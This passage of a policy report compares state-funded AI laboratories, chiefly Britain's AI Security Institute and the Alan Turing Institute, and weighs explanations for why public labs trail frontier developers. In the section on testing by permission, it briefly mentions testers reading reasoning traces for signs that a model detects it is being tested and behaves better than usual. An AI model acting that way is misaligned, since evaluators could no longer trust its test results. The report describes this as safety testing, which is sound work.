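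How developers use the results is harder to see. Narayan (2026), a minister, says in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that testing has identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say dozens were found before release. Neither account gives the number that companies fixed or would have found without help. Irving says much of the institute's influence happens behind the scenes, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot assess it.

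### Research, software and grants

The institute's researchers also publish scientific research. In one study, published in *Science*, they and academic colleagues had about 77,000 people discuss political questions with AI models to find out what makes the models persuasive. Few university groups could have paid for an experiment of that size.

Staff have also helped to train small models for research. Stephen Casper of the institute co-wrote a study on removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data before training. He told Christ Church, Oxford, that the resulting model could not pick up the dangerous abilities even after attempts to train it further. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can remove safety rules added later. The study also shows that some of the institute's staff know how to train a language model, although a small research model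 is far easier to train than GPT-6.2 Astra.

Inspect, the institute's software for running tests, may be its most widely used product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other countries' institutes and independent testers use it, including some in the United States. It is free and, like BAAI's FlagOS, is shared infrastructure, so new testing bodies don't each have to write the same programs again.

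The institute says its research grants total more than £15 million. Its largest scheme, the Alignment Project, offers researchers up to £1 million each, and up to £5 million in cloud-computing credits from Amazon. Resolution describes it as a £30 million project. The higher figure probably includes contributions from the other governments, charities and companies that the institute invited to join. Grants avoid the limits of the pay scale, since professors and non-profit staff can do the work without becoming civil servants. But choosing good projects takes the same expertise as doing them, and the alignment team that ran the scheme has lost several members to Resolution.

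### Testing by permission

The institute's most valuable resource is pre-deployment access, a developer's permission to test a model before its public release. According to the June 2026 job advertisement, the institute also has access to several companies' reasoning traces, which ordinary customers do not get. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before it answers. Testers can use these traces to look for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested and is behaving better than usual.

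All of this is voluntary, since no British law obliges a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the arrangement briefly broke down when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American agencies had tested them. An official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said the US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and also gave the reason "Because they're American companies".

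Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model, which was available only to a group of American organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in the same week that the White House request became public. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

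The American government reversed its decision in October, again allowing developers to share unreleased models with Britain, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a Telegraph report. A day after the Telegraph's report, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

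Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. That is the time between the first newspaper report of the request and the report of its withdrawal. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before the request became public. Even 17 days is long when developers release important models every few weeks.

If the institute lost early access, it could still test closed models on the day of their release, as any customer can, and download open-weight models without permission. But it could no longer look for faults before millions of people were using a model. It would also know little about models that companies never release to the public, or release only to American organisations, and those may be the most dangerous.

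Depending on the goodwill of the companies whose models it tests also gives the institute a reason to soften its criticism. The Trends Report presented combined results to show general trends, which spares individual companies embarrassment. But the institute has also published evaluations of named models, and it reported publicly that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested. Its public record contains no evidence that it has suppressed a bad result, though suppression would be hard to detect.

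Britain could make testing a legal condition of selling a frontier model in the country. Developers might then release their models later in Britain than elsewhere, and a British law could not override an order from the US government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest the institute rely less on early access. They want it to help set standards for private British testing companies and do more research on how to verify developers' claims. They also warn against spreading its technical staff too thinly.

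An American testing body would be in a stronger position than the UK institute, because the companies are under American jurisdiction and the White House has already changed what they do just by asking. It would still need to hire testers, and Britain's experience with hiring is encouraging. The institute has recruited from the same talent pools as industry, which the Federation of American Scientists thought a traditional government office could not do. But it needed a sympathetic regulator, an allowance worth almost as much as the salary, and a mission that people would take a pay cut for.

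## The Alan Turing Institute: a second British institute under the same government

The British government also funds an older AI body, the Alan Turing Institute, usually called the Turing, which has had a much more troubled recent history than the AI Security Institute. The Turing hires from the same labour market, and its public money comes mainly from the same department, through a research council. But it is a charity with university members, whereas the AI Security Institute is part of a ministry. In April 2026 the Turing's main funder concluded that its strategic alignment and value for money were not yet satisfactory.

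### A charity with five university members

The Turing opened in 2015 as the national institute for data science, and the government added AI to its remit in 2017. Its members are the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). EPSRC belongs to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's main research funder.

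Under the founders' original agreement, every board member could veto a decision, and the board took part in operational matters. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) criticises this arrangement. For the review, seven outside experts spent much of 2023 reading the Turing's documents, interviewing staff and partners, and drawing on two separate audits. They found that decisions were slow and that the universities had kept their vetoes after they stopped paying towards the core budget.

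The panel thought much of the research was very good. It praised a project with the air-traffic service to build an AI system that could control a section of airspace. But some people in British AI told the panel that a single university could have done the Turing's work, and some academics complained that the institute competed with them for grants. Others disagreed. The panel also struggled to work out how the Turing had spent its core grant, and the auditors could not confirm staff costs on some projects because staff had not filled in timesheets consistently. EPSRC was partly to blame for the poor planning, because it had recently been giving the Turing its core grant one year at a time.

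The panel recommended at least £15 million a year for at least five years, provided that the Turing changed its governance and produced a clearer strategy, a business plan and a financial plan. The Turing rewrote its constitution in February 2024. Each founder can still have one trustee on the board, but there must be at least as many independent trustees, and the independent chair has the casting vote. In May, EPSRC awarded £100 million for the five years to March 2029, starting at £18 million and rising by £1 million each year.

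The core grant pays for rent, management and some research, and the Turing has to find the rest elsewhere. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2024-25* lists a total income of £49.0 million, including about £14.4 million through a subsidiary that handles its partnership with the defence and security services and £9.5 million from research partners. The Turing spent £58.1 million that year, a quarter of it on grants to other institutions. The AI Security Institute's annual budget is not much larger, at £66 million, so budget size explains little of the difference between them. However, the Turing had less freedom in how it spent the money, because many of its partners were paying for particular projects.

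With so many partners, the Turing had taken on several hundred projects in five years. Its new strategy reduced its themes to defence, the environment and health. During 2024–25, before ministers asked it to turn to defence, its leaders reviewed more than 100 projects and closed, spun out or completed 78 of them.

Some of the work that continued is impressive. Aardvark, a weather model described in *Nature*, replaces the whole chain of forecasting programs with one AI model and runs on a desktop computer. The Turing says it is as accurate as the American weather service's global system while using about a tenth of the available data. University of Cambridge researchers built it with the Turing's support, so it is difficult to judge how much of the credit belongs to the institute, as it was with the part-time professors in Beijing.

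The Turing has done little with large language models. In spring 2025 the government commissioned a six-week project to find out how small a model could be and still reason well about a specialised task. The team produced a model with 3 billion parameters that answers questions about medical symptoms and fits on a laptop. The Turing reports that it performs about as well as the best large models on that task. Such a model is useful for a hospital that cannot send its data elsewhere, but it provides little evidence about whether the Turing could train a large general model.

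### The turn to defence

In July 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote to the Turing's board proposing that it concentrate on national security, defence and "sovereign capability", meaning technology under British control. Lord Vallance, a science minister, confirmed this in a parliamentary answer (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). He said the Turing had made progress but still needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects.

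Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the Turing's funding. In August some of them complained to the Charity Commission and warned that the Turing was at risk of collapse, according to the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*. They also accused its leaders of misusing public funds and failing to fulfil its mission. The leaders acknowledged that recent months had been "challenging" for staff.

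On 15 August the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Douglas Gurr, told Kyle that the Turing would "step up" its defence work. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) reports that they also promised to continue environmental and health research where it supported the government's aims and the interests of private funders.

The Turing could not easily refuse. The core grant was only a little over a third of its income, but it paid for the building and the administration, which other funders rarely want to support. In March 2025 the institute had £11.1 million in free reserves, enough for about seven months of operating costs.

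Innes, who had been in the post since 2023, announced her departure on 4 September, saying it was the "right time for new leadership" (Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025)). The board wanted her successor to work more closely with defence and security partners, according to Electronic Specifier's *CEO of Alan Turing Institute steps down amid strategic shift*. Liz Kendall replaced Kyle soon afterwards. Gurr left in spring 2026 to chair the competition regulator, as Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’* reports. Within a year, the minister who had asked for the change and both of the people who accepted it had left their posts.

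Narrowing the Turing's work had been a reasonable idea since at least 2023, but choosing defence as the main subject was more controversial. Timothy Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, said the defence focus was not "inherently problematic" but objected to its use as "cover for broader institutional failure" (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*). Changing the research subject does not fix a management problem. But defence already provided a large part of the Turing's income, and government departments have secret data and problems that a single university would find hard to work on.

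The episode supports one of Nighohossian's objections to government AI, that new political leaders will want to change its direction. EPSRC awarded the five-year grant two months before the Labour party took office, and a year later a Labour minister asked the Turing for different priorities, even though it is an independent charity.

### The funder's review

The five-year grant came with a midterm review. UKRI had already bought a separate 11-day review in early 2025 for about £15,000 before tax, according to its contract notice, *Provision of Reviews for the Alan Turing Institute gateway 3 Review* (2025).

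For the midterm review, a panel assessed whether the Turing was delivering the focus, performance and strategic contribution that UKRI expected of a national institute. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* calls the review independent, but does not name the panel or describe its evidence, so the conclusions are harder to check than those from 2023. The panel found "clear evidence of scientific excellence" alongside the unsatisfactory strategic alignment and value for money. It made five main recommendations:

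- a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core
- stronger governance and a more open way of setting priorities
- a return to outside scientific advice and scrutiny
- closer work with important partners, including seats for them on the board
- a framework for measuring value for money, agreed with EPSRC.

The finding on strategic alignment is weak evidence of poor management, because the government had changed the strategy. In 2023 the outside experts supported a plan with three themes, and EPSRC then funded it. The 2026 panel's preferred mission closely resembles the one in Kyle's letter. The finding on value for money is more serious, because the 2023 panel and auditors had also found problems with the Turing's finances, well before anyone demanded a shift to defence.

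UKRI asked the Turing and its incoming chief executive for a plan by September 2026, which independent assessors would then examine. The Turing has at least adopted the new language. Its September advertisement, *Chief Technology Officer*, gives the institute's mission as "to secure the UK's national resilience for the age of AI", but a month later the Turing still listed the environment and sustainability among its main research areas.

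The Turing also needed new leaders. It advertised for a chief scientific officer over the summer and also for a chief technology officer, whose predecessor had left in May 2025 after seven months. In the September advertisement, the institute suggested the job might suit someone who has "built serious AI systems in a frontier AI lab".

*Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (Times Higher Education, 30 November 2026) reported that academic reviewers had found "positive progress" on value for money and thought the Turing was on the right trajectory. Their review may be the independent assessment that UKRI had promised. However, the plan had been due only two months earlier, so the reviewers can have seen few results from it.

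### Pay at the Turing

In June 2026 the Alan Turing Institute advertised for a researcher to study how attackers could use AI to break into computer systems. It offered a two-year contract with a salary of £45,505 to £51,465. At the AI Security Institute, the lowest technical salary is £65,000, and most researchers can expect to start at £85,000 or more. The jobs may not be equally senior, but the Turing wanted someone with a research record who could lead a piece of work independently.

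The ministry therefore pays more than the charity, although the charity is free to set its own salaries. The Turing's staff costs were £31.5 million in 2024–25, so raising everyone's pay by half would cost almost as much as the core grant. Raising the salaries of 20 security researchers from £50,000 to £90,000 would cost only £800,000 a year, plus pensions and tax. The Turing could find that much, but its other staff would probably object.

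Defence work also makes hiring harder. Candidates for the security job had to be eligible for Developed Vetting, a high level of government clearance, and say whether they had lived in Britain for the past ten years. Nationality, place of birth and foreign connections can also be obstacles for candidates for many of the Turing's defence posts. The AI Security Institute restricts only some of its technical posts in this way.

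The Alan Turing Institute now wants to train language models as well. Its October 2026 advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, offers a permanent job at £96,000 to £115,000. The scientist would lead a team that develops models from "medium-scale pre-training" through to versions for small devices, and would also have to help find the money, data and computing power. The top salary equals the most that the AI Security Institute would normally pay an exceptional new researcher with no programme to run. The Turing seems to be starting with recruitment, whereas Switzerland had a supercomputer ready before it decided to train Apertus.

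### What two cases can show

| | AI Security Institute | Alan Turing Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Mission | testing frontier models and studying their risks | broad research in data science and AI, now centred on national resilience |
| Owner | a government department | no owner; a charity with a research council and five universities as members |
| Pay freedom | civil-service scales plus a large technical allowance | set by trustees, within a tight budget |
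| Age | started in 2023 | started in 2015 |
| Access to private models | early access to unreleased models, by agreement with developers | no known arrangement |

It is tempting to pick one row and treat it as the explanation. A critic of universities would choose the owner, and the AI Security Institute's recruiters would probably choose pay. The comparison cannot settle the argument, because the two institutes differ in all five respects at once. In the simplest case, the effects add up:

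difference in results = mission + owner + pay + age + access + luck

Even without luck, an analyst has only one difference between the two institutes from which to estimate the effects of five features. Separating those effects would require at least six institutes with suitably varied designs. The effects may also depend on one another. For example, high pay might attract good researchers only if they also get to study unreleased models. Britain has tried two of the 32 possible combinations of these five yes-or-no features.

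Some of the differences cause others. Companies give the AI Security Institute early access to their models partly because its work is testing them and partly because it belongs to the government, and that access helps it recruit. Its age also matters, because it started after ChatGPT came out, with a single job and no old projects to close, while the Turing had spent years building partnerships around other kinds of data science.

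The two institutes also lack a common measure of results. The AI Security Institute can count the models it has tested, but the Turing's job included research, training and bringing universities together. EPSRC and UKRI have published outside panels' criticisms of the Turing, whereas much of the praise for the AI Security Institute comes from its own staff and the government. A similar panel might also find faults at the AI Security Institute.

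Changes within one institute are a little more informative, because its age and location stay roughly the same. The Turing changed its constitution in 2024, but UKRI's panel still wanted stronger governance two years later, so the board members' vetoes were probably not the whole problem. Its mission is now moving closer to that of the AI Security Institute, while its legal form and low pay have not changed. If its work improves over the next few years, that would be some evidence that the old mission was at fault, though the new chief executive could also be the reason.

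## Why state-funded laboratories trail, tested against the cases

The two British institutes differ in too many ways to show what made one of them more successful. The laboratories in China, Abu Dhabi, Switzerland and Singapore combine money, chips, pay and purpose in other ways, so comparing them can at least rule out some simple explanations of why state-run laboratories trail frontier developers. Six common explanations are too little computing power, low pay, no customers, too many missions, weak penalties for failure, and a mission that never included competing. Several could apply to the same laboratory.

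### Too little computing power

If a shortage of chips were the main problem, a state-run laboratory with as many chips as a private developer should build roughly as good a model. State-run laboratories should also do best with small models, which need the fewest chips.

The K2 Horizon models fit this explanation. The Abu Dhabi university's 36-billion-parameter model came close to the top, but its largest model was well behind. Falcon-180B also fits, since it lost its position to a Meta model trained with ten times as much computation. Universities may be the clearest case. After visiting private developers and Tsinghua University in April 2026, White reports in *Eight Days in China* that even China's top universities lack the computing power for deep experimental research and rely on partnerships with companies.

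Other laboratories had enough chips and still produced disappointing models. Apertus took slightly more computation to train than Meta's Llama 3 70B and scored far lower. China Telecom used about twice as much computation as DeepSeek to train a model that was weaker than DeepSeek's on most tests. Peng Cheng Laboratory trained two very large models on its own computer, and hardly anyone used them.

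A defender of the explanation could answer that the final training run is only part of the computation. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing for a model is between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Two laboratories that each used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the final run could therefore have used about 7 × 10²⁴ and 24 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. The laboratory with the larger total could have tried several learning rates before choosing one, which the Swiss team had no time to do. This answer is good for Apertus but weaker for Peng Cheng Laboratory, which had years to experiment on its own machine, although it shared the machine with many other users.

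### Chip controls and foreign data centres

American chip controls complicate the Chinese cases because they would hold a laboratory back whoever owned it. A Chinese state laboratory's lag behind the American leaders has two parts:

total lag = private Chinese developers' lag behind the Americans + the state laboratory's lag behind private Chinese developers

If the controls affect everyone in China equally, they can explain why private Chinese developers trail the Americans, but not why state laboratories also trail DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.

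Zhipu and BAAI are worth comparing because both are in Beijing and drew on Tsinghua University. According to White, the US added Zhipu to its Entity List in January 2025, two months before it added BAAI. Zhipu still came close to the frontier with GLM-5.2, so being on the list does not by itself keep a Chinese developer far behind.

The early export controls also had only a modest effect, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the rules. The controls therefore do little to explain the weakness of models from 2023. By mid-2025, Singer and Sheehan thought the chip shortage might be hurting more, and possibly delaying DeepSeek's next model.

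But the controls may have affected state laboratories more than private ones. DeepSeek's parent company had its own stockpile of chips, and White reports that several Chinese developers ran substantial parts of their training in Singapore and other places where they could still use the best chips. He does not name them, and the developers he visited were private, so it is unclear how many state laboratories did the same. A provincial laboratory or state telephone company that is supposed to promote Chinese chips probably used foreign data centres less. If so, some of the private developers' lead came from better chips.

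A new American rule restricts this route. BIS (2026), the export-control bureau of the US Commerce Department, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by working remotely through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that since 19 November 2026 suppliers have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence.

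The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". To get this figure, one multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

A threshold of 760 H100s is low for training a large model. White reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which implies about 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need about a year to do that. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips abroad without a licence to run experiments and finished models, but they would need a licence to rent enough to train a large model at a competitive speed.

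The rule creates something like an experiment, because it should hurt private developers that rent abroad more than state laboratories that train at home. A rough estimate of how much foreign data centres had helped would be

contribution of foreign chips ≈ rise in private developers' lag − rise in state laboratories' lag.

Suppose the private developers' lag behind the Americans grew from 5 months to 9, and the state laboratories' lag from 14 months to 15. The private developers' lead over the state laboratories would have shrunk from 9 months to 6, so foreign chips had probably accounted for about 3 months of the original lead. If the lead stayed at 9 months, foreign chips would look unimportant, and explanations such as staff and focus would become more plausible.

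Researchers would have to choose the state laboratories carefully. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds on models from Alibaba and Zhipu, so it would fall behind whenever they did. China Telecom is a better comparison because it trains its own models on Huawei chips. The results will also take time, since developers may release models in early 2027 that they trained before the rule took effect, and American officials may grant licences.

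### Pay and the pull of private firms

The usual argument about pay is that governments limit what their researchers can earn, so the best ones work for companies. If pay is the main problem, state-run laboratories should lose people mostly to better-paying developers and trail least where private salaries are modest.

British evidence that low pay holds back state-funded laboratories is mixed. The AI Security Institute pays much more than the Alan Turing Institute and has a better recent record, though the two differ in many other ways. But the AI Security Institute hired people from frontier developers while paying far less than those companies, and the leaders whose destinations are known left for a non-profit and universities.

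China is a harder test for the explanation. AI researchers at private companies there earn a fraction of what Americans do, according to White, and new-type research institutions are allowed to pay market wages. The pay gap between public and private laboratories should therefore be smaller than in America, yet the private developers are clearly ahead. White found that DeepSeek had about 300 people, most of them in their mid-twenties. Zhejiang Lab had more than 2,000 employees, and most of its researchers had doctorates, so it did not have a general recruitment problem.

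Headcount may be the wrong measure, however. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier developer to argue that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can separate a leading laboratory from an average one, which is why someone at the 99th percentile may earn fifty times as much as someone at the 75th. A state-run laboratory could hire hundreds of good people and none of these few. But money can also attract the right individuals without producing a good team. jhallard describes how Meta hired top researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and, by early 2026, had still not rejoined the leading American developers.

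Ownership probably mattered more than salary to the founders who came through BAAI. Yang Zhilin holds just over half of Moonshot's main Chinese company, and White reports that Moonshot was valued at $20 billion in May 2026. No realistic pay rise at a public laboratory could match the value of that stake, and a researcher who wants to run a company would have reasons beyond money to leave.

### The cost of AI for each researcher

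Salaries are also becoming a smaller part of what a researcher costs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI at $2,400 a day, valued at the list prices that outside customers pay. If a government laboratory gave 100 staff the same amount for 220 working days a year, it would pay

$2,400 × 100 × 220 = $52.8 million.

To match OpenAI's use of AI, the UK AI Security Institute would have to spend $528,000 a year per person, nearly three times its highest technical salary. Doing this for 100 people would take 61 per cent of the institute's annual budget of £66 million, or about $87 million at $1.32 to the pound.

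The calculation assumes all 100 people use the median amount every working day. A few very heavy users could raise the average well above the median, while a tester might need less AI than someone who designs new models. It also assumes the institute would pay list prices. OpenAI runs its own models at cost, and a large customer could negotiate a discount. The institute could save more by running open-weight models on public computers, but its researchers would then have weaker tools than OpenAI's.

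Any fixed budget for researchers' AI use soon goes out of date. Mink reports in the newsletter The Rundown AI that the median OpenAI researcher was using a little over $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds that growth had recently outpaced the half-yearly or yearly changes a government department might plan for.

| AI use per researcher per day | Annual cost for 100 staff | Share of the institute's budget |
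|---|---|---|
| $600 (mid-August 2026) | $13.2 million | 15% |
| $2,400 (OpenAI's November report) | $52.8 million | 61% |
| $4,800 (after one more doubling) | $105.6 million | 121% |

Spending on AI cannot keep doubling every month for long, and higher spending does not produce proportionately more research. This cost also cannot explain why WuDao or PengCheng.Mind had so little success, because developers used far less AI in their own research at the time. But it gives companies that own a frontier model a new advantage, because they get the best research tools early and at cost, while a public laboratory has to buy them later from the companies it is trying to catch.

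### No customers

A developer with customers earns money for its next model and can use their questions, corrections and complaints as training data. jhallard describes both as flywheels, because a better model brings more users, who help to make the next one better. A laboratory without customers might therefore start well and then fall steadily behind.

Several cases follow this pattern. WuDao 2.0, PengCheng.Mind and Falcon-180B were large models for their time, but none led to a product that paid for a bigger successor. Customers also force a developer to make its models easy to use. An engineer at Zhipu told White his team had a month before each release just to make sure the two most popular programs for running open models would work with the new model from the first day. By contrast, people who wanted the advanced version of PengCheng.Mind had to fill in an application form.

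DeepSeek is the obvious exception. A hedge fund's profits paid for its V3 and R1 models, and its business team still had fewer than 10 people in 2026. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had 226 million monthly users for its assistant Doubao at the end of 2025, but White ranks its general language model behind the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Having many users is neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the frontier. China Telecom and China Mobile also have hundreds of millions of telephone customers, who have been of little obvious help in training models.

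Customers may matter more for staying near the frontier than for getting there. DeepSeek eventually turned to outside investors, and White says every Chinese developer he visited had needed outside capital because subsidies were not enough. Investors provided much of this money in the expectation of future customers. Moonshot's revenue passed an annual rate of $200 million in April 2026, but it had raised nearly 20 times as much, $3.9 billion, in about six months. A government could provide that much money without waiting for customers, but it would find the users' data harder to replace.

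Government records are one possible substitute for data from users. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, find that contracts and regulations tightly control what private AI companies may do with such records, and that the companies often use public, synthetic or their own data instead. A state-run laboratory might get better access. But hospital files and tax records contain little about how to fix a program or answer a stranger's question, which is what frontier developers learn from their users.

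### Several missions at once

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 why it can be a mistake to reward people for results when they have more than one job. Suppose an employee divides her time between task A, whose results are easy to measure, and task B, whose results are not. Her employer pays

pay = fixed salary + bonus rate × measured results of task A.

If a worker earns a bonus for time spent on task A but not on task B, a higher bonus rate draws her time away from B. If B is important enough, the best bonus rate can be zero. In the standard example, teachers who are paid by test scores may neglect whatever the tests leave out.

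A city that sponsors a laboratory can count its papers, parameters, satellites and start-ups, but it cannot easily tell whether the team is getting better at training models. jhallard makes the same point about the American government, which could check benchmark positions and audit trails but would struggle to observe how fast a laboratory turns ideas into better models. If sponsors reward what they can count, laboratories are likely to produce many countable results and put too little sustained work into any one model.

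This explanation fits much of the Chinese record, including BAAI's parameter counts, Zhejiang Lab's unrelated early projects and the chips that PanGu-α lost partway through training. It also fits the hundreds of projects at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The more successful public bodies tended to have fewer tasks. The AI Security Institute mainly tests models, and Singapore's team concentrated on a few languages.

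But private companies can have many missions too. Google sells advertising, runs a cloud business and studies proteins, and still trains some of the best models. Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models, tests other developers' models and helps to write national standards, yet it has probably done better at language models than any other Chinese government laboratory.

Holmström and Milgrom's remedy of dividing the tasks among different people may explain these exceptions. Google has a separate organisation for its Gemini models, with its own staff and a large supply of chips, and the rest of the company can pursue other goals without interrupting it. Shanghai AI Laboratory has released models continuously since 2023, so its model builders have evidently had some protection from its other work. On this view, a public laboratory could have several missions if each had its own team and nobody could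 take that team's computers halfway through a training run.

### Weak penalties for failure

The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state firms that lost money in socialist economies expected the government to rescue them, so their managers had less reason to control costs or abandon bad projects. He called this the "soft budget constraint."

In the 1990s, Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed how a government can behave like this even when each decision makes sense on its own. Suppose a ministry has spent $100 million on a computer that needs another $60 million to finish and will then be worth $80 million. The whole project loses $80 million, so the ministry should never have started it. But once the first $100 million is spent, it is sensible to pay $60 million more for a machine worth $80 million. A laboratory that foresees this has less reason to get the project right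 the first time.

If so, state-run laboratories should be expected to continue failing projects for longer than companies would. BIGAI has pursued its alternative to large language models for six years without comparable success. Cloud Brain III and Zhejiang Lab's satellites are well behind schedule, but their sponsors continue to pay. Singer and Sheehan describe similar behavior among buyers of AI. State-owned companies and local governments with billions of dollars in debt rushed into projects using DeepSeek's models, partly because officials wanted to show that they were following national priorities.

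But several public laboratories changed course without going bankrupt first. AI Singapore gave up training models from scratch after one generation. BAAI stopped competing on parameter count, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute moved from one very large model to smaller ones, and the Turing closed, spun out or completed dozens of projects. In Guangdong, new-type research institutions have no guarantee of state money.

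Private AI developers can have soft budgets too. DeepSeek was under no pressure to make money when it built its best-known models. American developers have lost billions of dollars while investors waited for profits. jhallard expects that Washington would rescue a large one if it were failing, because its collapse would damage so many other companies.

Kornai's idea concerns whether funding continues after bad results, and state-run and private laboratories may still differ in this. Investors tolerate losses while a developer's models improve, but they would probably leave if the models fell two years behind. BIGAI has not faced that test. However, a soft budget also protects unfashionable research that may turn out to be right. Kornai's idea better explains why weak projects survive than why so few state-run laboratories produced a strong model.

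### A mission that was never to compete

Some laboratories trail frontier developers because nobody asked them to compete. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models, Zhejiang Lab worked on telescopes and satellites, and the Swiss wanted a model with lawful, public training data. Cheng and Lim show that the Chinese central government mostly gave the role of competing to others. The Ministry of Science and Technology named "AI national champions", most of them private companies, although in other industries the state often works through companies it owns.

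A respectable economic argument supports dividing the work like this. In 1997, Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked when a government should provide a service itself and when it should hire a contractor, if no contract can fully describe the quality it wants. Their main example was prisons. In their model, the person in charge can look for ways to improve the service and ways to cut its cost.

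A contractor who finds an improvement bargains with the government over it and gets half its value. A public manager gets less because the government could carry out part of the improvement without her:

contractor's gain = ½ × value of the improvement

public manager's gain = ½ × λ × value of the improvement

Here λ is the share of the improvement, between 0 and 1, that depends on the manager's own involvement. If the improvement is worth $10 million and λ is 0.4, the contractor gains $5 million and the public manager $2 million, so the contractor will try harder. But the contractor keeps all the savings from cutting costs, even if the cuts damage the service in ways the contract does not cover. A public manager needs approval for such cuts and gains less from them.

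Governments should therefore own services where hidden cost-cutting is dangerous and leave those that depend on innovation to private firms. Building frontier models depends heavily on innovation, and a successful developer can sell to millions of customers, so the private reward is even larger than in the economic model. In safety testing, a contractor could save money by running fewer or easier tests, and the government might not notice until something went wrong. That risk favors public ownership, but testing also needs new ideas, so the argument is weaker than it is for prisons. China's rules for new-type research institutions narrow the difference in incentives by letting inventors take shares or part of the income, but at BAAI many of the largest rewards still went to people who left.

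A laboratory that falls behind can always say afterwards that competing was not its mission, so documents from before the results are a better guide to its aims. BAAI's plans from 2021 and the Falcon team's claims for its largest model show that both laboratories meant to compete, so their later modesty partly results from falling behind. The mission explanation is much more convincing for Zhejiang Lab, whose early projects had little to do with language models.

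### Seizing a laboratory instead of building one

Nearly all of this evidence comes from newly built laboratories. If a government seized OpenAI or Anthropic, the company would already have chips, customers and an ambitious mission, so a lack of these could not explain its performance in the first month. The question would be how quickly it lost those advantages.

jhallard expects it to lose most of it. The argument begins with a real dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of War threatened to use emergency production powers against Anthropic and then designated the company a supply-chain risk. jhallard imagines how a longer conflict could develop:

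1. The government obtains a model, which is out of date within months, and then demands the newest one.
2. It finds that the model refuses some military and surveillance tasks, and forces the company to train a version that will do them.
3. The staff comply but work more slowly and cautiously. Three or four important researchers leave within a month, and others have to take over systems they do not fully understand.
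4. Investors worry about further interference. The company can no longer raise enough money for the computing power it has promised to buy.
5. The government rescues it in return for seats on the board, more reporting and more classified work, which requires security clearances.
6. Customers and the remaining ambitious staff go elsewhere, and the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

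A steel mill would survive such treatment better because its value is in its equipment and a known process. jhallard argues that a frontier developer has no fixed process and that much of what its researchers know has never been written down. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle.

This is a thought experiment by an insider, who may overestimate how much depends on colleagues. The essay contains a counterexample. Anthropic's founders were senior OpenAI employees who left over disagreements about safety, and OpenAI went on to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them. Losing a group of leading researchers did not ruin OpenAI, but it could still offer replacements money, shares and an exciting place to work, while a nationalised company on civil-service pay could offer less.

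DeepSeek is a partial test of how a private laboratory fares under state pressure. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that, after R1, provincial officials began screening its potential investors and told headhunters not to approach its employees, and that some employees had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek still released V4 in April 2026, so tighter state control did not destroy it within a year or so. But its founder remained in charge, and the restrictions made it harder for staff to leave. American officials could use visas to pressure foreign researchers, as jhallard notes, but could not easily stop an American from resigning.

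The record of newly built laboratories is most useful for judging what happens after a takeover. It shows that ministers change priorities, sponsors add missions, and researchers with good ideas may leave to start companies. A seized developer would be exposed to all three risks. The British evidence on pay may be too encouraging, because everyone at the AI Security Institute chose to work for the government, whereas the staff of a seized company would have chosen a private employer.

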